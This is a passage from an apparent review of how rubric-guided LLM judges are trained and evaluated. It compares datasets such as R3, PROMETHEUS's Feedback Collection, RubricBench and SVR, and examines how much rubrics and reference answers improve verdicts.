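The 1,000 rubrics may also be less varied than their number suggests. To check their variety, the researchers measured how much wording pairs of criteria share, and found little overlap. But a good paraphrase also shares little wording with the original, so this check can't show how many separate ideas the rubrics contain.

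### R3: from 4 million examples to 4,000

Anugraha and colleagues began with over 4 million examples from 45 public sources, including chat preferences, maths and code problems, and checks on whether a summary is faithful. Collecting DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on all of them would have cost too much, so they first cut the pool to 20,000.

They set a quota for each source by hand. Within each source, they turned every example's instruction and input into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings, and grouped the embeddings into clusters. They took a quarter of each cluster's picks from nearest its centre. They then added examples one at a time, always choosing the $x$ with the highest value of

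$$\text{MMR}(x) = 0.5\,\text{sim}(x, c) - 0.5\,\max_{s \in S}\,\text{sim}(x, s)$$

Here $c$ is the cluster's centre, $S$ is the set of examples already chosen, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings, at most 1. Suppose a question about refunds has a similarity of 0.9 to the centre and 0.95 to a question already in the set. Its score is 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025. A question about warranties, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5, scores 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so it joins the set first.

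The researchers added rubrics only after this step, so the sampling favours a variety of tasks and doesn't account for criteria. For comparisons and binary verdicts, they used the templates described earlier. For single-answer scores, they kept the source's own rubric if it had one and otherwise asked GPT-4.1 mini to write one. They then applied the two filters described earlier, for wrong verdicts and for easy cases, which also changed what kind of data was left.

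| Share of examples | 20,000 set | 14,000 set | 4,000 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and binary verdicts | 73% | 84% | 72% |
| Single-answer scores | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| The two main maths and code sources | 30% | 41% | 47% |
| PROMETHEUS and PROMETHEUS 2 training data | 23% | 16% | 15% |

By these shares, the first filter removed about 59% of the single-answer scores but only 20% of the comparisons, presumably because matching a label on a five-point scale is harder than picking one of two answers. Only about a quarter of the answers labelled 3 survived. The filters also increased the share of maths and code, where the correct answer should win under almost any rubric, and reduced the share of data with the most specific criteria.

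Anugraha and colleagues tested their sampling method by training the same 14-billion-parameter model on a random sample. Accuracy fell from 83.5% to 77.0% on RM-Bench and from 90.2% to 86.6% on RewardBench, another test of choosing the better answer. It fell by 2.2 and 1.5 points on two sets of right-or-wrong questions. The base model scored 81.5% on RM-Bench and 88.7% on RewardBench, so training on the random sample made it worse on both. If the random sample also lacked the hand-set quotas, part of the gap comes from a different mix of sources. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better or correct answer, so the result is better evidence for varying the tasks than for varying the criteria.

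### Who decides the correct score

The Feedback Collection treats the target score as the correct one. This takes little effort and works for any rubric, but none of the four steps checks whether a response meant to earn a 2 deserves a 2. Deliberately written flaws may also be easier to spot than those in real answers.

In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) extended this method to other languages. They kept the 1,000 English rubrics and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new instructions and responses in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. For each language, they produced 10,000 scored examples and 10,000 comparisons, in which the higher-scored response wins, as in PROMETHEUS 2. They added 80,000 translations for the judge to grade. They provided reference answers for only half of the new instructions and source texts, so that the judge would learn to work without one.

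They tested these additions one at a time on a 7-billion-parameter judge. MM-Eval is a set of comparisons in up to 18 languages, and LitEval measures correlation with human rankings of literary translations. For the last column, the judge picked the best of 30 answers from a small model. The figure shows how often that pick is expected to beat the model's ordinary answer.

| Added to the English data | MM-Eval accuracy | LitEval correlation | Win rate of picked answers |
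|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.6% | 0.284 | 61.4% |
| English data translated into 3 languages | 62.8% | 0.222 | 66.5% |
| New data written in 3 languages | 64.8% | 0.316 | 68.7% |
| New data written in 5 languages | 66.2% | 0.337 | 66.1% |
| Translations to grade | 67.5% | 0.422 | 59.7% |

Data written directly in a language did better than translated data on all three measures, but no single addition was best on every measure. The choice of base model affected MM-Eval accuracy more than the added data did. With the English data alone, switching from Mistral to Qwen2.5 raised accuracy from 54.3% to 64.6%. Of the additions, only the translation task introduced new criteria.

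A second source of labels is a stronger model's grades for existing answers. For *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compiled 200 short principles by hand, such as favouring clear language without jargon, and used 150 of them for training. Ten models answered each prompt, trying to follow a principle, and four leading models scored and ranked the answers. The researchers kept the longest ranking in which at least three of the four supported every pairwise preference. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 comparisons. Combining four models' judgments should remove one model's quirks, but not biases that all four share. People checked the rankings in the test set but not in the training set.

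The third source is human judgment. *Foundational Autoraters* (Vu, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) trained a family of judges called FLAMe on 5.3 million judgments collected from earlier research. The researchers wrote the task definitions by hand and spent three to four hours per dataset consulting the original authors to settle ambiguities. Some of the labels are indirect, since the code data pairs correct programs with buggy ones. The collection has 102 tasks but fewer distinct sets of criteria, because the researchers counted similar tasks from different datasets separately. It averages about 52,000 judgments per task, whereas the Feedback Collection has 100 examples per rubric.

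In *SedarEval*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write the rubrics as well. Their dataset contains 1,000 questions, mostly with objective answers. Five people proposed questions and kept only those that all five approved. The researchers then dropped questions on which five models scored about the same. For each remaining question, three people discussed and wrote a rubric listing points to award, points to deduct and useful background knowledge. The team also trained a model to generate such rubrics.

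People scored real models' answers by these rubrics without giving reasons. GPT-4 then supplied the reasoning, and the researchers kept it only where GPT-4's score matched the human score. This filter raised exact agreement with human scores from 59.3% to 66.4%, and the correlation from 0.765 to 0.829. Like R3's filter, it may also make the judge overconfident.

Fan and colleagues found that training only on judge examples can weaken a model's general ability, which is a reason to include ordinary instruction data as well. When they trained a finished chat model further on judge examples alone, it scored 458 on a test of general ability, against 730 for their baseline. Mixing judge examples with ordinary instruction data from the start kept the score at about 685. Vu and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary instruction data to preserve general ability.

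### How much of the criteria people wrote

| Training data | Criteria | Who wrote the criteria | Who set the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Collection | 1,000 rubrics | Researchers wrote 50, GPT-4 the rest | GPT-4, writing to a target score |
| M-Prometheus additions | The same 1,000, plus translation grading | As above for the 1,000 | Claude, writing to a target score |
| R3 | A rubric for each example, mostly from templates | Researchers (templates), GPT-4.1 mini, source datasets | Source datasets, where DeepSeek-R1 agreed |
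| RewardAnything | 150 principles | Researchers | Four models, by consensus |
| FLAMe | 102 task definitions | Researchers | Mostly people |
| SedarEval | 1,000 rubrics | Three people per question | People |

At most 50 of the Feedback Collection's rubrics (5%) are human-written, and they cover at most 5,000 of its 100,000 examples. M-Prometheus reuses these rubrics and adds no human-written ones for general instructions. R3 takes about 9% of its 14,000 examples from the Feedback Collection. If its sampling and filtering kept examples at the same rate for every rubric, only about 60 of those examples have human-written rubrics, though R3's other sources may contribute a few more.

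SedarEval and FLAMe use far more human input, but it is narrower. SedarEval's rubrics work like answer keys, and FLAMe applies a small number of criteria to a huge number of answers. Other models wrote almost all the detailed criteria these judges were trained on for open-ended qualities such as tone or formality.

### Why the same answer needs more than one rubric

A judge may not learn to read rubrics even if it is trained on 1,000 excellent ones. This is an inference from how the data are built, though some experiments are relevant.

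As already noted, every instruction in the Feedback Collection comes with exactly one rubric. Let $g(x)$ be the rubric that goes with instruction $x$, and let $f(x, a, r)$ be the correct score for answer $a$ under rubric $r$. For every training example, then,

$$f(x, a, r) = f(x, a, g(x))$$

The right-hand side depends only on the instruction and the answer, so in principle a judge could fit every score in the training data without using the rubric. In practice it would have to infer the rubric from the instruction, but a rough approximation is often enough. Kim and colleagues describe the instructions as closely tied to the rubrics. To train a judge on broader criteria, they therefore used FLASK instead of attaching new rubrics to the same instructions.

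The remedy is contrast data, in which the same answer appears under several rubrics with different correct scores. Take two replies to the kettle customer:

| Reply | Score for accuracy | Score for formality |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty, with the correct 30-day limit | 5 | 2 |
| Formal, with a wrong limit of 14 days | 2 | 5 |

If the training data contain only the formality scores, a judge can get both right by always rewarding formal wording. If they contain all four scores, each reply has two different correct scores, so a judge that ignores the rubric can be right at most half the time. Its average cross-entropy loss on the score can't fall below log 2 (about 0.69), while a judge that reads the rubric can reach 0. It also can't learn which reply is better, because both replies' scores average 3.5.

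If the training data contains few contrasting pairs, a judge can ignore the rubric and still get most scores right. When a share $c$ of the examples come in such pairs, it can be right on $1 - c/2$ of the scores, which is 95% when $c$ is 10%. The scores within each pair also have to differ. A reply that deserves a 5 for both accuracy and formality doesn't train the judge to tell the two rubrics apart.

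*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces RPR, a dataset of this kind for comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each prompt and two criteria that favour different answers. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion is whether the answer gives nutritional and historical facts, and the other is whether it covers the economic impact. The training set has 10,167 paired samples. In a check of 100 samples, people agreed with 97% of the labels.

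Their results partly support the inference. On Preference Bench, a test built in the same way as its training data, PROMETHEUS 2 chose the labelled answer 95.0% of the time without the criterion and 95.1% with it. A judge can evidently do very well on such data without the criterion, perhaps partly because one answer is often better by any standard. On RPR, the same judge scored 50.3% without the criterion and 79.9% with it. So PROMETHEUS 2 does use criteria when it can't choose well without them, even though its training did little to reward this.

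Training on contrast data made a clear difference. Pitis and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from RPR and a general preference dataset. Its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 98.5% on new RPR prompts, and from 67.9% to 78.7% on Multifaceted Bench, where different system prompts call for different answers to the same question. They also told judges to prefer bad answers on Preference Bench, so a judge that followed the instruction would disagree with the original labels. The trained model agreed with the labels 29.3% of the time, down from 50.5% before training. PROMETHEUS 2 agreed 71.1% of the time.

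The 98.5% probably overstates the skill. In the pizza example, the answer that suits the economic criterion also uses the word "economic", so a judge could often choose correctly by matching words. The researchers made the right choice fairly easy once the criterion is known, to avoid ambiguous labels. The smaller gain on Multifaceted Bench is likely a better measure of what the judge learned.

Contrast data with human labels also exist, though few developers seem to have collected them for this purpose. FLAMe includes HelpSteer, in which people rated the same responses separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a verbose but correct response provides contrast. *RLBFF* (2025) draws on human labels for seven yes-or-no properties, such as whether an answer repeats itself or leaves out key information, but uses them to build a test of 487 comparisons. Labels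 for single criteria, as in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also provide contrast when an answer meets some criteria and fails others.

A judge can't learn from ordinary preference data how its verdict should change with the rubric, because each pair has one preferred answer and the training target is the same whichever rubric the judge receives. Jiang and colleagues used this kind of data for RUBRIC-ARROW. *CDRRM* (2026) also starts from preference pairs, then has a teacher model justify each preference using a generated rubric, but the preferred answer stays fixed.

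### Quantity or variety

Several results suggest that choosing training examples well matters more than having many of them. R3's 14-billion-parameter judge scored 90.2% on RewardBench after training on 14,000 examples and 89.3% after training on 4,000 with the same lightweight method. Vu and colleagues got 87.0% on RewardBench with about one twenty-fifth of the training examples used for the original FLAMe, which scored 86.0%. However, they chose the mix by measuring how each dataset affected performance on RewardBench itself, so their result doesn't show that so few examples would prepare a judge for rubrics written later.

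A modest number of criteria can also be enough to improve a judge. After training on 150 principles, Yu and colleagues' judge reached 81.9% accuracy on 50 others, up from 71.3% for its base model. But when they used the same data for supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, accuracy fell to 62.3%, so the result also depends on the training method. When the criteria are known in advance, variety may be unnecessary. Kim and colleagues found that a judge trained on FLASK's 12 rubrics did better on FLASK than PROMETHEUS, which was trained on 1,000 rubrics.

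None of these comparisons changes the number of rubrics while keeping the number of examples fixed, so there is fairly good evidence for varying the tasks but only suggestive evidence for varying the criteria. How the criteria are paired with answers may matter more than either. PROMETHEUS 2 was trained on about 300,000 examples, nearly nine times as many as the judge trained by Pitis and colleagues, but was much worse than that judge at following an instruction to prefer bad answers. Both judges have 7 billion parameters and start from Mistral models, though they differ in other ways. One inexpensive test would be to grade each response in the Feedback Collection under a second rubric that also fits the instruction, then train on the examples where the two scores differ.

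## How much does the rubric improve verdicts?

PROMETHEUS could in principle have learned to score well without using its rubrics. Kim and colleagues tested this with an ablation, in which they retrained the 7-billion-parameter version with one part removed at a time: the rubric, the written feedback, or the reference answer. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each version's scores and GPT-4's.

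| Version of PROMETHEUS 7B | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| No rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| No written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| No reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The seen rubrics are the 1,000 from the training set, paired with new instructions. The unseen ones are 50 new rubrics that the researchers produced the same way. Vicuna Bench has 80 prompts with answers from real chat models, and the researchers wrote its rubrics by hand.

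Without the rubric, the correlation fell by only 0.02 on seen rubrics but by 0.10 on the other two tests. We'd expect this if the model could partly infer a familiar rubric from the instruction. Starting from Code-Llama (a model built for programming) instead of Llama-2-Chat lowered the correlation on unseen rubrics to 0.761, nearly as much as removing the rubric did.

On Feedback Bench, the reference answer appears to matter much more than the rubric, but it contains some of the same information because GPT-4 wrote it to earn a 5 under that rubric. A formal reference letter, for example, suggests that formality matters. The table has no version that lacks both the rubric and the reference answer, so it probably understates how much a rubric would help a judge that has no reference answer.

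A bigger limitation is that these correlations measure agreement with GPT-4, not with people. On Feedback Bench, the target is the score that GPT-4 was told to aim for when it wrote the response. When GPT-4 graded the responses for the unseen rubrics in the ordinary way, its scores correlated at only 0.743 with those targets, about the same as PROMETHEUS without a rubric. So a judge can do well on this test partly by learning what GPT-4 writes when told to aim for, say, a 2. On Vicuna Bench, the targets are scores that GPT-4 gave as a judge. Kim and colleagues also compared PROMETHEUS with human graders, but only on 45 responses and without the ablated versions. Their ablation therefore can't show whether the rubric brings verdicts closer to human ones.

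Anugraha and colleagues trained a version of R3 without the rubric and tested it against labels that don't depend on GPT-4's scores. In two of their four benchmarks, BBH (difficult reasoning problems) and MMLU-STEM (science and maths exam questions), the judge decides whether an answer is correct.

| Benchmark | Base model | R3 without rubrics | R3 with rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 81.5% | 76.3% | 83.5% |
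| RewardBench | 88.7% | 87.9% | 90.2% |
| BBH | 91.8% | 85.1% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-STEM | 93.2% | 91.9% | 94.5% |

The judge without rubrics did worse than the untrained base model on all four benchmarks. This is odd, because R3's rubrics for comparisons and right-or-wrong questions are mostly templates. A template can't indicate whether the answer to a logic puzzle is correct, yet removing it lowered the BBH score by 6.8 points. A possible explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 was given a rubric when it wrote the reasoning that R3 imitates. If Anugraha and colleagues kept that reasoning and removed only the rubric, R3 would have learned to discuss criteria it wasn't given. The drop may then come largely from this mismatch in the training data, so it isn't good evidence that the criteria themselves were useful.

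### Rubrics written by people

Most of the rubrics in these two training sets came from models or templates. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether human-written criteria do better. They selected 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, looking for cases that a careless judge would get wrong. In some, the instruction had several requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse answer was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least 1.5 times as long as the better one. A third group required the judge to check the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

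Two annotators independently wrote criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Prompted judges then compared the same answers without a rubric, using a rubric they had written themselves, and using the human-written rubric.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human minus own |
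|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |

Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics it wrote itself. Self-written rubrics usually added only 2 to 7 points, although DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19.

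These gains would be smaller on ordinary answers, because a judge that is already right nine times out of ten has much less room to improve. Without a rubric, two of these judges did worse than the 50% they would have scored by guessing, presumably because the worse answer so often looked better.

The human rubrics also settle what a good answer should do before the judge starts, a decision that has little to do with careful grading. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric rewarded correct arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

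The effect is strongest for safety. Gemini-3-Flash, using a checklist method called OpenRubric, got 25.3% of the safety pairs right with its own rubrics and 91.3% with human-written ones. In one pair, the human-written rubric required a refusal, while the model-written one rewarded the answer for supplying everything the user asked for.

People also judge badly when the rubric is poor. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics but only 61% with Gemini-written ones. Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Most of the gap therefore comes from the rubric, not from the judge's ability to apply it.

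The remaining 9-point gap between people and Gemini when both use the human rubrics probably comes from mistakes in applying them. Zhang and colleagues describe a judge that found an answer had failed a required criterion but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Training on rubric-based verdicts might reduce such mistakes, but they gave the human rubrics only to prompted judges.

More computation didn't help the models write better rubrics. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 rubrics per instruction instead of 4. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria and 85.3% with up to eight.

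### When a model's own rubric makes things worse

Zhang and colleagues found that five rubric-writing methods reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and that 54% to 76% of the criteria the methods wrote matched none of the human ones. The matching was strict, so some of the extra criteria may have been reasonable. But if a judge scores by counting the criteria met, several irrelevant ones can outweigh the one that matters.

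Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, also used RubricBench and found no overall benefit from self-written rubrics. Five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it rose from 40.2% to 46.7% on the same benchmark. Differences in the grading instructions probably explain the discrepancy, and they evidently matter more than whether the judge writes itself a rubric.

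On easier benchmarks, self-written rubrics made verdicts considerably worse. Across twelve scores from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. But its score on precise instruction following rose from 67.5% to 70.2%, probably because those instructions already state most of the criteria.

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found even larger drops. It tested two judges on JudgeBench, which has difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, and on PPE, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

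| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama-3.1-405B, JudgeBench | Llama-3.1-405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Recursive refinement | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Rubrics written from the prompt alone lowered both judges' scores by at least 10 points on each benchmark. Ties may account for some of this drop, since two good answers can easily meet every item on a generic checklist.

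The last row shows Shen and colleagues' remedy. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers, then proposes criteria. If more than two of the samples meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "explains the refund policy" might become "gives the 30-day limit" and "says how the shop will pay the refund". The system then discards criteria that repeat others or favour a weak model's answer over a strong model's. It stops after 15 rejected proposals, and by then the average rubric has grown from about 7 criteria to about 20.

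Having more criteria doesn't help much if they all measure the same thing. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a weighted set of criteria picks the wrong answer. In a simplified form, it is

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion tends to favour the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and coincide. If $m$ equally good criteria have equal weights and every pair's errors have correlation $\rho$, the limit is the same as for $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. With $\rho = 0.5$, 20 criteria have the same limit as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent ones. Shen and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of overlapping criteria, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 70.0% with equal weights to 73.3%.

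Part of the improvement depends on which models supply the sample answers. Shen and colleagues normally used samples from both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and accuracy was 17.7 points higher than with no rubric. With samples from GPT-4o alone, accuracy was 62.3%, which is 11.0 points lower than with both. On maths and code questions, Gemini's answers may have contained the correct solution, which the rubric could then include, making it partly a reference answer.

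### Learning criteria from preferences

Sun and colleagues came closest to matching human rubrics. They had a model describe what separated the preferred answer from the rejected one in a set of 36,591 preference pairs, and they collected the descriptions into a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For each new prompt, their system, SVR, picks six criteria from the bank and compares answers $a$ and $b$ by the sum

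$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, w_i\, z_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's verdict on that criterion, from 1.25 (strongly for $a$) to −1.25 (strongly for $b$). The system learns $\alpha$ and $w$ from the preference pairs, and it chooses $a$ if $F$ is positive.

Suppose one kettle reply has the correct deadline and the other is more formal, so the verdicts are 1.25 on the deadline and −1.25 on formality. With equal weights, they cancel out. If the combined weights $\alpha_i w_i$ are 1 for the deadline and 0.25 for formality, $F$ is 1.25 − 0.31 = 0.94, and the reply with the correct deadline wins.

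With SVR's criteria, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% with human rubrics and 59.0% with its own. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Most of the gain depends on the learned weights, which come from human preferences in HelpSteer3, a dataset that also supplied pairs to RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed training examples whose wording overlapped with the tests, but the two sets can still reflect the same annotators' tastes. A user with an unusual rubric also can't rely on weights learned from what people generally prefer.

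SVR doesn't seem to have produced the same criteria as the human rubrics either. The two sets of criteria led to different verdicts on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. For example, when one user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, SVR's criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the rewritten text.

SVR also had almost no advantage on the twelve easier scores, averaging 87.2% compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. Within RewardBench 2, SVR raised accuracy on precise instruction following from 67.5% to 81.9% but lowered it on safety from 83.3% to 72.4%.

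Training a rubric writer on preferences isn't enough to improve verdicts. Rubric-ARM, which alternates between training its rubric writer and its judge, scored 48.6% when Sun and colleagues ran it on RubricBench. When GPT-OSS-120B judged with Rubric-ARM's rubrics, its accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 55.2% with no rubric, so the rubrics were probably a large part of the reason for Rubric-ARM's low score.

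### One sentence of criteria

A user who doesn't want to write a full rubric can give the judge a one-sentence instruction instead. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) did this for five categories of RewardBench 2. For maths, for example, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. They fixed the sentences before collecting any results, so they couldn't have chosen the wording that happened to score best.

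The judge gives each of four answers a score from 1 to 10, and its verdict counts as right only if the correct answer alone gets the highest score. Lail and Markham also tried averaging the scores from eight separate calls.

| Judge | Calls per answer | Standard instructions | With one added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 71.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 72.3% | 74.1% |
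| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 82.7% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8 | 79.2% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 84.8% | 85.8% |

The sentence added between 0.7 and 3.0 points of accuracy at almost no cost. Averaging eight calls helped GPT-5.4 about three times as much, but at five times the price. Some of the sentence's benefit may come from reducing ties, which count as errors. With one call, the share of ties fell from 20.4% to 17.4%, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by the same three points.

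The gains by category are less consistent, and the same sentence can apparently help one judge and hurt another. GPT-5.4's accuracy on maths rose from 61.2% to 73.2% with one call, while on precise instruction following it fell from 34.0% to 32.1%, well within the margin of error. Sonnet 4.6 instead improved on precise instruction following, from 38.1% to 44.5%, but got worse at maths, where its accuracy with eight calls fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. Lail and Markham had turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results might differ for judges that use it.

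### Safety rubrics for individual prompts

More specific rubrics brought larger gains in a safety study. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, began with 84 categories of harm. For each category, a model drafted a specification of dangerous and permitted behaviour, which experts then revised. A model called Hy3 then turned the relevant specification into a rubric for each prompt. The average rubric names four or five specific harms, each with exemptions such as neutral factual discussion. A response is unsafe if it contains any of these harms and no exemption applies.

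Li and colleagues compared three ways of instructing a judge against human labels for 236 responses.

| Judge | Generic safety prompt | Category specification | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |

The rubric raised agreement with people by 5 to 9 percentage points over the generic prompt, or 12 to 21 of the 236 responses. Four trained safety classifiers, which apply a fixed definition of harm, agreed with people on 69.1% to 87.3% of responses. With the rubric, even the small Qwen judge agreed with people more often than any of the classifiers did.

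The category specification (middle column) already contains a detailed policy, yet the judges did hardly better with it than with the generic prompt. Working out in advance what the policy meant for a particular request did help. Hy3 wrote the rubrics, which might have given it an advantage as a judge, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained slightly more from them.

These rubrics were also model-written, but they helped, whereas self-written ones often did harm. This may be because Hy3 wrote them from a policy that experts had checked, so it didn't have to work out what to assess. Expert reviewers found 251 of 252 sampled rubrics reasonable.

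The judges also agreed more with one another when they used the rubrics. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.77 with the generic prompt and from 0.83 to 0.86 with the rubrics. This is useful for anyone who wants to switch judges, but it isn't further evidence that the verdicts are right, because judges that share a rubric will also share its mistakes.

### How much of the gain comes from the rubric

The comparison between human-written and self-written rubrics on RubricBench best isolates the effect of the criteria's content, because the judge, the answers and the grading procedure stay the same. Comparing a rubric with no rubric also changes how the judge works, since a judge with a checklist goes through the answer one item at a time. Li and colleagues' comparison helps separate these effects, because their category specification gave the judge plenty of written criteria and still produced little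 improvement.

The evidence is weaker for trained judges. Kim et al. and Anugraha et al. removed the rubric before training, so each compared two different judges. It is cleaner to train one judge and withhold the criterion only when it grades. When Pitis et al. did this with PROMETHEUS 2, the criterion made a large difference on the contrast data in RPR but almost none on Preference Bench.

The gain in agreement depends mostly on whether the rubric tells the judge something it wouldn't have worked out without it. Telling a strong judge in one sentence what to focus on adds at most 3 points over RewardBench 2 as a whole. A rubric that applies an expert-reviewed safety policy to a specific request adds 5 to 9 points. Human criteria add more than 20 points on pairs chosen to mislead the judge. But on ordinary preference benchmarks, where GPT-OSS-120B was already right 87% of the time, SVR's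 learned criteria added only 0.2 points.

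## When does a reference answer help, and when does it mislead?

In Kim and colleagues' ablation, PROMETHEUS performed worse without a reference answer than without a rubric. A reference can contain the solution, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. This makes grading easier as long as the reference is right, the judge follows it, and the judge can identify which differences from it matter, but any of these conditions can fail.

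### Grading by comparison

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, treat a judge without a reference as a solver. It works out its own answer to the question and passes the answer it is grading if the two match. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers and the judge's own answer is right with probability $c$. The judge then passes a correct answer with probability $c$. It passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. If its mistakes fall evenly on the $k-1$ wrong answers, this happens with probability $(1-c)/(k-1)$. The chance that a correct answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, counting ties as half, is then

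$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

A judge that would get 70% of four-option questions right itself passes 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, for an AUC of 0.8. A judge that would get only 25% right is guessing, and its AUC is 0.5. If the first judge tends to choose the same wrong options as the answering model, so that it passes 30% of wrong answers, its AUC drops to 0.7. Chen and colleagues found that judges' scores were no better than chance on research mathematics, but usable on factual and graduate-level science questions.

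A reference replaces the judge's own answer in this comparison. If the judge can always recognise a match, $c$ becomes the share of references that are correct. So a reference should help when it is right more often than the judge would be, and it should help weak judges most. But some references are wrong. *No Free Labels* (2025) had to correct the wrong ones in MT-Bench by hand before using them.

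The model applies only to questions with a single right answer and no rubric. Even on those questions, a judge can sometimes notice a wrong unit or an invalid step without solving the whole problem.

Some facts, such as the kettle shop's 30-day limit, are also impossible for any judge to work out. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges 1,100 claims to check, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so chance is 0.5. Without the document, the judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, even though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. The study tested source documents rather than reference answers, but a reference answer that contains the missing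 fact should help for the same reason.

### References from a stronger model

In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested reference answers with 11 open models as judges, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges picked the better of two answers in five datasets with human verdicts, and saw each pair in both orders. GPT-4o, which was stronger than all 11 judges, wrote the references.

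| Instructions to the judge | Who wrote the reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | No reference | 72.3% |
| Detailed | No reference | 73.7% |
| Basic | The judge itself | 73.3% |
| Basic | GPT-4o | 74.0% |
| RefMatch: choose the answer more like the reference | GPT-4o | 77.7% |
| RefEval: detailed, with guidance on using the reference | GPT-4o | 79.1% |

With the basic instructions, a reference from GPT-4o added only 1.7 points. RefEval, the paper's best method, has the judge check facts against the reference, consider how the reference succeeds, and mark down content that goes beyond it. These instructions seem to matter at least as much as the reference.

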